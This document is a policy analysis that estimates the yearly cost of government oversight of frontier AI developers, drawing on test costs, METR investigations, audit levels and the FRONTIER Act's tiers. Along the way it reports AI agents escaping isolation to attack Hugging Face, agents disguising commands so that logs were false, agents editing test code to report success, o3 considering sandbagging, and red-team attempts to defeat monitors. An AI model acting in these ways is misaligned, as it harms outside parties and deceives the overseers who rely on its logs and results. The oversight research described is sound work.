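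IFP's estimate of $850 million requires a British budget of only about £550 billion, which is closer to what government departments spend on their own programs, excluding state pensions, welfare payments and debt interest. If IFP used such a figure, it should also have excluded Social Security and debt interest, which total about $2.6 trillion, from the American budget. Its estimate would then have been roughly $550 million.

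Any of these results would exceed CAISI's current funding, but they are weak evidence of what it needs. The cost of testing a model doesn't depend on the size of the country doing the testing, and UK AISI and CAISI test many of the same models. Comparing the dollar amounts directly is more useful. IFP's full version would cost $84 million, and CNAS put UK AISI's fiscal 2026 funding at $88 million. The similarity isn't strong confirmation, though, because IFP checked its own staffing figure against UK AISI's.

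### The case for a leaner agency

The best argument for a smaller center is that other agencies and companies can do part of the work. An executive order puts the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse that works with AI companies to find and fix software vulnerabilities, and has it co-lead a classified test of models' cyber abilities, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government*. The Energy Department has secure computers and nuclear weapons experts. IFP expects other agencies to help build the weapons-related tests. It also thinks industry already tests general capabilities well, so it assigned few staff to that work even in the full version.

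Outside organizations could lower the cost further. CAISI already takes guest researchers and works with nonprofits, and Mahmood describes a federal program that lets a university or nonprofit lend an employee to an agency and pay part of the cost. If private verifiers audited the developers, the center would only have to supervise the verifiers.

AI may reduce the number of engineers needed, because building tests is largely software work. IFP repeated its figure of 184 staff even in a report about AI taking over that kind of work. If 35 people with good AI tools could do the work of 70, the center would save about $16 million a year before paying for the tools. Those tools need computing power, which is another reason to doubt the 8 percent.

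A center with a $10 million appropriation would also struggle to spend $84 million well in its first year. The administration's 2027 request is close to IFP's limited version and would be a reasonable first step even for someone who favors the full version.

Some of these savings are less real than they look. When the Treasury builds a cyber test, taxpayers still pay for it, and the Treasury is new to this work. Borrowed experts can go back to their employers when a crisis ends or a better project comes along. A center that relies on industry's own capability tests has little basis for challenging a company's results when they are wrong.

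A budget of about $26 million seems defensible if the center only tests new models for a few severe risks and the Energy Department provides secure computers. It would probably be too small if the center also had to respond to emergencies or supervise verifiers. Congress has so far been more willing to add duties than money. When the House Science Committee approved Obernolte's bill in June, it added research on how AI models reach their answers and an assessment of how far AI is automating AI research, but left the authorization at $20 million a year, which would pay for 44 people at IFP's rates.

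## Estimate what it costs to oversee one developer

The agency budgets don't list the cost of overseeing one company, and no overseer seems to publish it. But in a few recent cases, outsiders who examined a developer disclosed how many people they used, how long they took or what they spent on computing. A budgeter can use these details to make a rough estimate of the yearly cost.

The cost has five parts: staff, the use of AI models, outside experts, secure premises, and the legal work of getting access. The first two grow with the number of models the developer releases. Building a test is a fixed cost, and an estimate that leaves it out will be far too low.

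### A $168 test

On December 1, 2026, UK AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra completed twelve runs and GPT-6 Astra eleven, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Multiplying each model's runs by its median cost gives a total of about $6,700, which excludes what UK AISI spent on an older model that failed every time.

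The network itself took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. If six UK AISI employees worked on it full time, they would have cost about $875,000, at the roughly $350,000 a year that IFP allowed for each person's pay, benefits and office costs. That is 130 times as much as the model usage, and it excludes SpecterOps's fee.

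Each developer's share of that cost depends on how long the test stays useful. UK AISI plans to run it on other companies' models, and if it is used once for each of ten developers, the building cost is $87,500 per developer. But both Astra models solved it in every completed run, so it can't show whether OpenAI's next model is any better. UK AISI is planning a new version, partly because a setup error gave the models more access than the researchers intended.

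Security adds to the expense. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. In October it described changes it had made to secure its test environment and the work that remained.

The cost of model usage is easier to estimate. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), at about $2.30 per million. The AI Security Institute gave several recent models about ten attempts each on an earlier simulated network, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. At the same price, that would cost about $2,300 per model. An overseer that ran twenty tests of this size on a new model, covering biology and chemistry as well as hacking, would spend about $46,000.

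The cost could fall or rise from there. GPT-6.2 Astra did the same job as GPT-6 Astra for about 40 percent of the cost. The AI Security Institute has also released a tool that stops a test once the results are precise enough, which should save some money. But the institute has found that a cap on an agent's computing power changes how capable the agent appears, so testers have reason to raise their caps.

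### The Hugging Face investigation

Investigating an incident can take far more computing than running a test. In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on August 26.

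The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices. A day of one person's time costs about $1,600 ($350,000 spread over 220 working days), so the eighteen person-days cost about $29,000. If all three worked on nothing else between the first visit on July 29 and publication, their time cost about $96,000. They also used roughly $400,000 of API credits (prepaid use of OpenAI's models), which OpenAI gave them free. The investigation therefore cost roughly $430,000 to $500,000, and the credits accounted for at least four-fifths of it.

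Much of the computing presumably went to analyzing transcripts. The researchers had about 1,300, each an extremely long record of one agent's actions and reasoning, and they had to leave most of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. If all the credits had gone to this analysis, it would have cost about $300 per transcript, more than GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run at Zero Energy. The true figure is lower because the credits also paid for experiments.

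About 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated were false in places, because agents had worked out how to disguise the commands they ran. An auditor would normally treat a company's logs as evidence, but here the researchers had to check the logs as well.

A budget should also allow for overruns. The original plan was for two days on site, but OpenAI invited the researchers back twice, first to answer questions about how it had compiled the data and then to give them a fuller set of transcripts.

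Even after six days, the investigation covered only seven agreed questions and left out OpenAI's own inquiry and its plans to fix the problem. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the researchers could not query the main model involved. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough investigation would require running every model involved, seeing complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behavior changes. If that meant retraining a large model, it could cost many times more than everything else combined.

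### METR's year at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is a better guide to an ordinary year. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, its researchers studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the speed-up came from AI itself. Anthropic gave them data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let them interview staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* says the work lasted about 11 weeks. If three people worked on it full time, answering just those few questions took 165 working days, which would cost about $264,000.

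This was one of at least eight pieces of work involving Anthropic that METR published in 2026. METR also reviewed four documents or parts of documents in which Anthropic assessed its own risks, including two sections of the company's August risk report, which it reviewed in October and November. It tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release, and one of its employees spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Another piece of work was a pilot assessment that also covered Google, Meta and OpenAI.

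If each of the four reviews took 20 working days, the test of Opus 5.5 took 30, and Anthropic's share of the pilot took 40, the total with the 11-week study and the three-week exercise would be 330 days. That is one and a half years of one person's time and would cost about $525,000. METR can afford such work because donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026, around four times its 2024 grant from the Audacious Project.

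An overseer new to a company would probably need longer. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February risk report, drew partly on non-public material that Anthropic had already shared with METR in other projects. A newcomer would have to request such material and learn to interpret it.

METR's work at Anthropic mostly covered AI systems acting against their developer's wishes and AI speeding up AI research. An overseer would also have to examine whether thieves could copy the company's models and whether criminals could misuse them. It would need to test more than one model a year, too. In about seven months of 2026, outside testers published findings on four OpenAI models (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra), a pace of roughly seven a year.

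Six releases a year seems a reasonable assumption for a leading developer. Testing five more models at 30 days each would raise METR's 330 days to 480. Three full-time people work 660 days a year, which leaves 180 for security, misuse and everything else. Each additional release would cost about $100,000, roughly half for staff and half for model usage. Overseeing a developer that released twelve models a year would therefore cost about $600,000 more than overseeing one that released six.

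### Negotiators, premises and outside experts

An overseer without legal powers has to negotiate access with each developer. For its four-company pilot, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote each company a private report and agreed with it on what METR could disclose before writing the public version. Any company could withdraw without explanation until it had approved the disclosures, and a withdrawal would have wasted much of METR's work on that company.

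Negotiation continues after the research is done. The private report on the Hugging Face incident contained more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed the METR team to publish thirty, so the researchers had to paraphrase others. Negotiation can also start long before the research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a statement from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who wrote that the process behind the November study began earlier in the year "in anticipation of progress continuing to accelerate".

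We don't have legal bills for these cases, so we have to guess the price. At $800 an hour, 125 hours of a lawyer's time each year would cost $100,000. An overseer with staff inside the company might need 300 hours of a lawyer's time a year, which would cost $240,000.

Office space costs little if overseers work in the developer's offices, as the three researchers did at OpenAI. Travel and well-protected laptops might come to $50,000 a year. Storing the developer's secrets elsewhere costs more, perhaps $500,000 a year for a guarded room with its own network and someone to run it. Outsiders who hold such secrets also attract attackers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, one involving a stolen key to publicly available models, although it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

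The secure site that the Federation of American Scientists wants would be far more expensive. Setting it up would cost $155 million to $275 million, or about $1.6 million to $2.8 million a year for each developer if spread over ten developers and ten years.

Outside experts supply skills the overseer's team lacks. SpecterOps did this for UK AISI, and the Redwood researcher worked for METR as a contractor during the Hugging Face investigation. At an assumed $2,500 a day, 60 days of work by biologists and security testers would cost $150,000, and 200 days $500,000.

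### What the audit levels demand

Auditors at the first of the four AI Assurance Levels mainly reach conclusions about a particular AI system. Judging by METR's record, three people could probably do that for one developer.

The company-wide review at level two also covers computing hardware and how managers make safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended AI behavior, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They also want auditors to have deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and suggest that an auditing firm lacking any of these should subcontract or join a consortium.

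Two people in each of those four fields make a team of eight. With only one in each, a resignation could stop part of the audit for months. The team also could not easily move on to another company after delivering its report. Under the proposal, each finding would state the conditions it depends on and would lapse when they no longer held, so someone would have to keep checking those conditions.

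Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to help run early pilots of levels three and four, but any price for those levels now would be a guess.

### Whether money can replace access

Companies resist giving outsiders access to their models' internals, so it would help to know whether an auditor could make up for less access with more of something else. Goyal and colleagues tested this with simulated auditors, each a small neural network that received some information about an AI model and had to answer one question about it.

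They varied access, data and computing power together. Access ranged from the model's final answer, to the numerical scores behind that answer, to the activity in its internal layers, starting with the last layer and working back to the first. Data was the number of questions the auditor could ask the model. Computing power was the size of the auditor network, measured in parameters, the numbers a network adjusts as it learns.

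For each combination of access ℓ, questions n and parameters p, they tried a range of auditor designs and kept the best score, P(ℓ, n, p). They then looked for combinations with equal scores. The auditor can replace some access with more questions if P stays the same when access falls and the number of questions rises, but not if adding questions alone leaves P unchanged.

In one task, the auditor had 4 to 100 questions to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, a common measure of bias. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models with biases of different sizes for this task, and found that data and computing power mattered more than access.

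Another task was to detect cheating, in which a developer runs the auditor's question through its model but reports the answer to a different question. Access was decisive for this task, and access to the model's early layers helped most.

The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to the first internal layer was crucial, while more questions and larger auditors helped modestly. When the auditors faced kinds of lies they had not seen in training, more access did not always help, but larger auditors still helped.

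How well extra questions can make up for a lack of access depends on what the overseer wants to find out. An overseer that can't see inside a hiring model can probably still measure its bias by asking it more questions, which is cheap. If the overseer suspects the company of doctoring the answers, more questions may not be enough.

The experiments are much weaker evidence about auditing a whole company. The largest simulated auditor had 200,000 parameters, and the calculation left out the cost of running the model under audit, so the exchange rates can't be converted into dollars. The models in the bias task had only five inputs each. More importantly, all three tasks had known right answers and the auditors learned from labeled examples, but nobody has a large set of AI companies labeled "careful" or "careless" on which to train an auditor.

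Goyal and colleagues say their method is for researchers in a controlled setting, and treat each score as a minimum because a better-designed auditor might do more with the same resources. They left out documents and logs, which they suggest others could add. Documents and logs make up much of the evidence in a real audit. It's hard to see what an overseer could buy to replace some of them, such as the minutes of a meeting where managers decided to ignore a warning.

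### A yearly price for three depths of oversight

Light oversight takes half of one person's time, spent testing the developer's public products and reading what it publishes. Standard oversight, roughly level one, takes a team of three, who also have access to models before release, internal documents and interviews. Deep oversight, roughly level two, takes a team of eight, some of whom work inside the company, and enough computing for one incident investigation a year.

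The usage figures assume six releases a year. Light oversight allows $10,000 per release, enough for about four tests at $2,300 each. Standard oversight allows $50,000, enough for about twenty tests. Deep oversight allows $150,000, because the team would also test versions without safeguards and use AI to read the results.

| Yearly cost | Light | Standard | Deep | Sourced or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
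| Staff | $175,000 | $1,050,000 | $2,800,000 | Cost per person sourced (IFP); team sizes assumed |
| Model usage, six releases | $60,000 | $300,000 | $900,000 | Price per token sourced (Help Net Security); releases and amount of testing assumed |
| Computing for one investigation | None | None | $400,000 | Amount sourced (METR); one a year assumed |
| Outside experts | None | $150,000 | $500,000 | Assumed |
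| Premises and travel | None | $50,000 | $500,000 | Assumed |
| Legal work and negotiation | None | $100,000 | $240,000 | Assumed |
| Total | $235,000 | $1.65 million | $5.34 million | Sum of the above |

The totals leave out fixed costs such as building Zero Energy, and they could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Staff is the largest cost at every depth of oversight. If an overseer had to spend $700,000 per person to compete with AI companies for talent, standard oversight would cost $2.7 million and deep oversight $8.1 million.

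An overseer could lower its costs by getting free computing from the developer, as METR does from AI companies. If the developer paid for all model usage, standard oversight would cost the overseer $1.35 million and deep oversight about $4 million, but the overseer would then depend on the company it was examining.

A financial audit of a large company costs much more than either level of oversight. American public companies disclose what they pay their auditors, and the largest technology companies generally pay tens of millions of dollars a year. At a round figure of $30 million, an audit costs about 18 times as much as standard oversight and nearly six times as much as deep oversight. At its third-quarter rate of spending, Anthropic would spend $30 million in about four hours and the cost of deep oversight in about 40 minutes.

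The $30 million cost of the financial audit is not a spending target for AI oversight, because the two jobs are too different. Financial auditors check large numbers of routine transactions, often across dozens of countries, against detailed written standards, and they can price next year's audit from last year's. Overseers of AI developers have few such standards or past prices to work from. The comparison is better evidence of what developers could afford. If a team of eight turned out to be much too small and deep oversight cost five times as much, it would still cost less than the financial audit.

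## Work out how many developers a budget covers

With a price for one developer, an overseer can turn a budget into a number of developers. Call the yearly budget B, the fixed cost F and the yearly cost per developer c. The number of developers covered, n, is the whole number of times that c goes into the money left after the fixed cost:

n = ⌊(B − F) ÷ c⌋

The brackets mean that any fraction is dropped, because an overseer can't do much with part of a team. If B is smaller than F, n is zero.

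No agency publishes its own F or c, so the counts below are illustrations, useful mainly for seeing which assumptions matter.

### IFP's budget as an example

The Institute for Progress (IFP) did not separate fixed costs from costs per developer in its $84 million estimate, but its budget lines allow a rough split. Only the $13.7 million for the 39 people who monitor AI progress and run evaluations clearly grows with the number of developers. The other lines are mostly fixed costs. IFP's allowances for overhead, contracts and computing raise the $13.7 million to about $17.8 million (13.7 × 1.1 × 1.18). Subtracting that from $84 million leaves about $66.2 million in fixed costs, F.

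Here c is the yearly cost of a team of eight, the size assumed for deep oversight. At IFP's rate of about $456,000 per person, that is $3.65 million. Dividing $17.8 million by $3.65 million gives 4.9, so the agency can cover four developers. Covering a fifth developer would take less than half a million dollars more.

A budget of $100 million, the amount in the amendment that Representative Obernolte withdrew, would cover nine developers. Roll Call reports that he called the $20 million in his own bill "insufficient". A budget of $155 million, the top of the Federation of American Scientists' range for its enlarged center, would cover 24. Raising the budget from $84 million to $100 million, a 19 percent increase, more than doubles the number of developers covered, because the first $66 million pays for the fixed work.

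There are probably only ten to fifteen frontier developers, so 24 teams would be more than the agency needs. Calculating the budget from the number of teams is more useful here. The fixed work plus ten teams would cost about $103 million, or about $121 million with fifteen teams.

The $27 million that the administration wants for 2027 would cover less than half of the fixed work, and the agency would need about $70 million before it could examine one developer this way. In practice, a small agency would cut its fixed work rather than its examinations. If it spent about 21 percent of its budget on examinations, as in IFP's full version, it would have $5.7 million for them, enough for one team of eight.

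### Which assumptions matter most

Besides examining developers, IFP's 39 monitoring staff would study how other countries use AI and help intelligence agencies decide what to collect. If 13 of them did only the latter two jobs, the remaining 26 would make up three teams.

The cost per developer is probably also too low, because the fuller price for deep oversight is $5.34 million. But F would fall if some of the people who build tests later moved to examinations. The table shows how many developers each budget covers when we change one assumption at a time.

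| Assumption | $84 million | $100 million | $155 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| F = $66.2 million, c = $3.65 million | 4 | 9 | 24 |
| F 20 percent higher | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| c 20 percent higher | 4 | 7 | 20 |
| c = $5.34 million | 3 | 6 | 16 |
| 35 of the 70 test builders move to examinations | 9 | 13 | 28 |

At $84 million, a 20 percent error in F reduces the number of developers the budget covers from four to one, while the same error in c doesn't reduce it at all. At $155 million, the two errors reduce the number equally. An agency with a tight budget should therefore worry more about its fixed costs, which are also harder to forecast.

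Some of these costs are rising. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that a customer wanted a harder version of a popular hacking test, built on serious, undisclosed software flaws. Information about one such flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Fifty flaws would cost $2.5 million to $5 million, and the higher figure would reduce the number of developers IFP's budget covers from four to three.

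New duties raise F too. If Congress gave the center $100 million and 20 of its staff had to supervise private verifiers, it would cover six developers instead of nine. Likewise, the federation's $155 million would cover eight developers instead of 24 if F included the $57 million or so that IFP's rates don't account for.

The number of developers to cover may also change. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that if companies could improve models without ever-larger training runs, many more of them would reach the frontier. He also asked how the EU's AI Office would spread its scarce resources over them. Covering five more developers with an eight-person team each would cost about $18 million a year, slightly more than IFP's whole examination budget.

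### Examining some developers closely and others lightly

An overseer can examine some developers in more depth than others. If a light examination costs $0.5 million, roughly one person's yearly cost at IFP's rates, the same $17.8 million pays for three deep examinations ($10.95 million) and 13 light ones ($6.5 million). That covers 16 developers, probably every frontier developer. Keeping all four deep examinations would leave money for only six light ones, seven fewer.

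These numbers depend heavily on the prices. At $5.34 million for a deep examination and $235,000 for a very light one, the budget covers ten developers, three with deep examinations and seven with light ones.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that a level-one audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a level-two audit about $1 million or more. Levels three and four could cost several million dollars a year. The figures for levels one and two cover a single engagement, which lasts a few weeks to a few months at level one, so they are lower than the cost of watching a company all year.

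They also describe what each level can find. A level-one auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor could spot obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents, but would mostly have to trust the documents. A level-two auditor could find out whether the company follows its policies in the areas examined, and whether it published only its most flattering test results. So the overseer would learn a fair amount about 13 models from 13 light examinations, but rather little about the companies that developed them.

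Some check on every developer could still discourage exaggerated safety claims. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) models an overseer that can conduct only a limited number of audits of parties that may lie about their type. If the number of audits falls below a threshold that grows in proportion to the number of parties, all of them claim to be the highest type. If developers behaved similarly, three deep examinations among fifteen companies might not stop the other twelve from exaggerating their safety. But the model includes penalties for lying, which neither CAISI nor UK AISI can impose, and a light examination deters only the lies it could catch.

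The FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would set two levels of oversight. According to the summary from Trahan's office, a developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years would need a yearly compliance audit. One with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending would also need a licensed verifier, with access to its records at any time, to judge whether its safeguards are good enough.

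### Developers that release more models

Costs differ widely between developers because some release many more models than others, and a single value of c doesn't show this. At standard depth, the $1.65 million for a developer with six releases consists of about $1.05 million plus $100,000 per release.

With $17.8 million, the overseer could cover 13 developers that each released three models a year, ten that released six, or seven that released twelve. When developers differ, the overseer can't divide the budget by a single c and has to add up each developer's cost until the total reaches the budget.

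Buying a separate level-one audit for every release would cost more. At Brundage and colleagues' prices, six a year would cost $1.8 million to $3.6 million per developer, so the $17.8 million would cover between four and nine developers. The reviews they propose after major releases could be narrower than full audits, because a separate deep review would cover slower-moving matters such as governance.

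Repeated testing is part of the cost of each release. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a project that spent about $40,000 running nine models through nine tests once each. That is about $4,400 per model, or $36,000 for eight runs of each test. The extra runs are worth the money because an agent's score on one customer-service test could fall from 60 percent on a single run to 25 percent when it had to succeed eight times. The $36,000 fits within the $50,000 of model usage per release allowed for standard oversight.

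### When to cover the largest developers

The formula gives the number of developers but not which ones. Starting with the largest and working down is the best use of the money if smaller developers carry less risk, each examination removes about the same share of a developer's risk, and all examinations cost about the same. Under those conditions, an overseer that skipped a larger developer to cover a smaller one could swap the two and remove more risk at about the same cost.

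Auditing a large company to a given depth might well cost about the same as auditing a small one, because the auditor doesn't need a much larger sample. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether people understand pieces of AI research work, with some of the pieces chosen at random. If a quarter of all pieces would fail, 17 random checks give a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75¹⁷), whatever the company's size, provided it has far more than 17 pieces to check. The failure rate matters much more. If only 5 percent would fail, the auditor would need 90 checks for the same chance, so a careful company costs more to audit than a careless one.

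The cost of model usage differs greatly between developers. *EarthVerse* (2026), a test of AI agents on earth science and natural hazards, cost $3,272 to run on Claude Fable 5 and $44 on DeepSeek V4 Flash. Running twenty tests of that size on each of six releases a year would cost about $393,000 for Anthropic's models and $5,000 for DeepSeek's. The difference is about a tenth of the cost of an eight-person team, so it hardly affects which companies to examine closely, but it would be most of the cost of a $0.5 million light examination.

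The conditions don't hold if a smaller developer carries more risk per dollar of oversight. In the invented example below, an overseer has $12 million left after its fixed costs. The points represent how much risk an examination would remove.

| Developer | Yearly spending on AI | Risk removed | Cost of examination | Risk removed per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $30 billion | 40 points | $4 million | 10 |
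| B | $20 billion | 30 points | $4 million | 7.5 |
| C | $12 billion | 20 points | $4 million | 5 |
| D | $2 billion | 18 points | $2 million | 9 |
| E | $1 billion | 12 points | $2 million | 6 |

Covering the three largest developers, A, B and C, removes 90 points. Covering A, B, D and E costs the same and removes 100. Neither D nor E is riskier than C, but the $4 million that pays for one examination of C pays for examinations of both D and E, perhaps because they release fewer models and have fewer systems to inspect.

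The advantage would disappear if the true values of D and E were a third lower than the overseer estimated, because the two together would then be worth 20 points, the same as C. If D refused to share internal records and examining it removed only 6 points of risk instead of 18, covering A, B, D and E would remove 88 points, and covering the three largest would again be the better choice.

Ranking developers by risk removed per dollar usually gives a good selection, but it can leave money unspent when the next examination is too expensive. With a dozen developers, a spreadsheet can check all 4,096 possible combinations instead. Estimating the risk scores is harder, because nobody knows how to measure them to within a third. An overseer that can't estimate them has some justification for using company size instead, as long as it takes into account small companies that have caused trouble before.

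### What automation does to the costs

AI tools can reduce both F and c. If they let five people do the examining work of eight, each team would cost $2.3 million, and IFP's $17.8 million would cover seven developers instead of four. If the tools also cost $1 million a year per team to run, the same money would cover five.

The evidence on using AI to build tests is fairly encouraging. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes an AI system that reads another agent's code and the records of its runs, then writes the criteria, test code and reports for evaluating it. About 65 percent of its evaluations ran and gave substantive results on the first attempt, and experts preferred its work in 79.5 percent of comparisons. AI can also check tests for faults cheaply. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) puts the cost at about $0.60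 per task, or $200 to $400 for a test with 500 tasks.

If AI halved IFP's cost of building tests and writing standards, the $16 million saved would raise coverage from four developers to nine. But writing evaluations of ordinary agents is easier than building a realistic company network or finding out whether a model could help make a weapon. Tests also become outdated faster as models improve. If a test costs half as much to build but lasts half as long, F doesn't change.

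The savings on c are smaller, partly because running the tests is a modest share of it. The Hugging Face article reports that older tests, in which a model answers fixed questions, can be cut to a hundredth of their size without much change in how models rank. Tests of agents can be cut at best by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Cutting the $300,000 of model usage in standard oversight by that much would raise coverage from ten developers to eleven or twelve.

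That method also keeps only the tasks that 30 to 70 percent of past attempts solved. This works for ranking models, but it discards the tasks that almost no model has solved, which matter most to an overseer looking for dangerous new abilities. *EarlyEval* (2026) instead tries to predict the outcome of a run before it finishes. It notes that a single pass through one software test cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive model, so stopping early could save substantial money, although an overseer might miss what the agent would have done next.

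Reading the records of test runs also takes staff time. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a method for giving some of this work to a small AI model while limiting the error rate. Assuming a person needs six minutes per record, the method saved 30 to 84 of every 100 hours of reading on four collections of records. On one of the seven collections tested, it could not safely take over any of the reading.

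Whether these savings matter depends on how long the records are. Running twenty tests ten times each on six releases a year produces 1,200 records. Reading them at six minutes each takes 120 hours and costs about $24,000, so even the best result would save only $20,000. If each record took two hours to read, as one from a long agent run easily could, the reading would cost about $480,000. The same percentage savings would then let the budget cover 11 to 14 developers at standard depth instead of ten.

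Overseers can't rely on scores instead of reading the logs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) lists cases where scores were misleading, including some where agents changed the test's own code so that it reported success. It also cites a case that no score would have revealed, in which OpenAI's o3 model considered deliberately doing badly on a test of its abilities, then answered honestly.

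Brundage and colleagues expect automation to lower the price of audits, but say overseers may need to use more computing for them as the stakes rise, which could cancel the saving. That seems likely for the leading developers, which have the longest records and the models best at hiding things in them. Automation may do more to lower the price of the cheaper, light examinations, and an overseer could use that saving to reach developers it currently leaves out.

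## Choose which developers to cover

An overseer with money for four deep examinations can use its own judgment to pick the four companies, but a law needs a rule so that companies know in advance whether its duties apply to them. Most laws on frontier AI use coverage thresholds, the amounts of computation, revenue or spending above which a developer falls under the law. These thresholds affect the budget as much as the cost per developer does, because they determine how many developers the overseer has to examine.

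### The tiers of the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed thresholds so far are in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill was in committee in September and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Any company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. This status doesn't expire, so a company that trained one frontier model in 2026 and then stopped training them would still be a frontier developer in 2036.

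The bill bases two higher tiers on the sum of a developer's revenue and its AI development spending over the previous 36 months, recalculated on the first day of every month.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
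| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier (IVO), with a report at least every six months |

The duties are cumulative, so a very large developer needs both the audit and the assessment. The Commerce Department could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident. An IVO would therefore need a standing team for each client, much as it would for the deep oversight priced earlier.

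The revenue test for the large tier is easy to pass, since $50 million over three years is only about $17 million a year. The spending test therefore mostly determines which developers fall in that tier. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, defended this approach in the announcement by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), because he wanted to reach the "handful of companies" building the most powerful models and spare startups.

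Affiliates count towards both sums, which should stop a company from hiding its size by moving its AI laboratory into a subsidiary. But the bill's definition of an affiliate looks faulty. It covers an entity that controls another, or is under its control, "through an intermediary". Read literally, that leaves out a parent company that owns a laboratory directly. Congress could fix this by copying the wording of California's law, which covers control "directly or indirectly".

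The regulator, a new under secretary of commerce, could raise any of the thresholds but not lower them. The bill requires the under secretary to consider advances in the efficiency of algorithms, which let developers build equally capable models with less computation. Such advances would usually be a reason to lower the thresholds.

### Who falls in each tier

No official list of covered developers exists yet, but public information is enough to judge whether most of the well-known ones are covered. The best source on computation is a list of very large models from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, though the list ends in mid-2025. It gives 4.6 × 10^26 operations for xAI's Grok-3 and about 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The highest estimates for OpenAI, Meta and Mistral at that time were below 10^26, and the list has no figure for Google's latest models. OpenAI,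 Google and Meta have released much stronger models since then and have very probably passed that threshold.

The money tests are easier to apply to large technology companies. Microsoft's total research and development spending was about $89 billion in its fiscal years 2023 to 2025, so it would pass the $10 billion test if about 11 percent of that went to AI development. Meta, Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, each spend more than Microsoft on research and development, and all four have revenue far above $5 billion.

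OpenAI and Anthropic also pass. Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026. Even if two-thirds of that went to serving customers, $6.3 billion would remain for development in nine of the 36 months.

xAI's own sales of AI products were small in 2025, but it merged with the social network X that year, and SpaceX bought the combined company in early 2026. The affiliate rule counts X's and SpaceX's revenue too, so xAI comfortably passes the $5 billion test.

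| Developer | Above 10^26 operations? | Money tests | Likely tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | Very probably | Pass both at the highest level | Very large |
| Meta | Very probably | Pass both at the highest level | Very large |
| xAI | Yes | Pass with affiliates | Very large |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Unclear; neither is on Epoch AI's list | Pass both at the highest level | Very large if above the line, otherwise none |
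| Alibaba | Unclear; its Qwen 2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 | Revenue passes; spending probably does | Very large if above the line, otherwise none |
| Mistral | Unclear; 2.1 × 10^25 for its largest model on the list | Revenue probably above $50 million; spending may be near $1 billion | None, or large |
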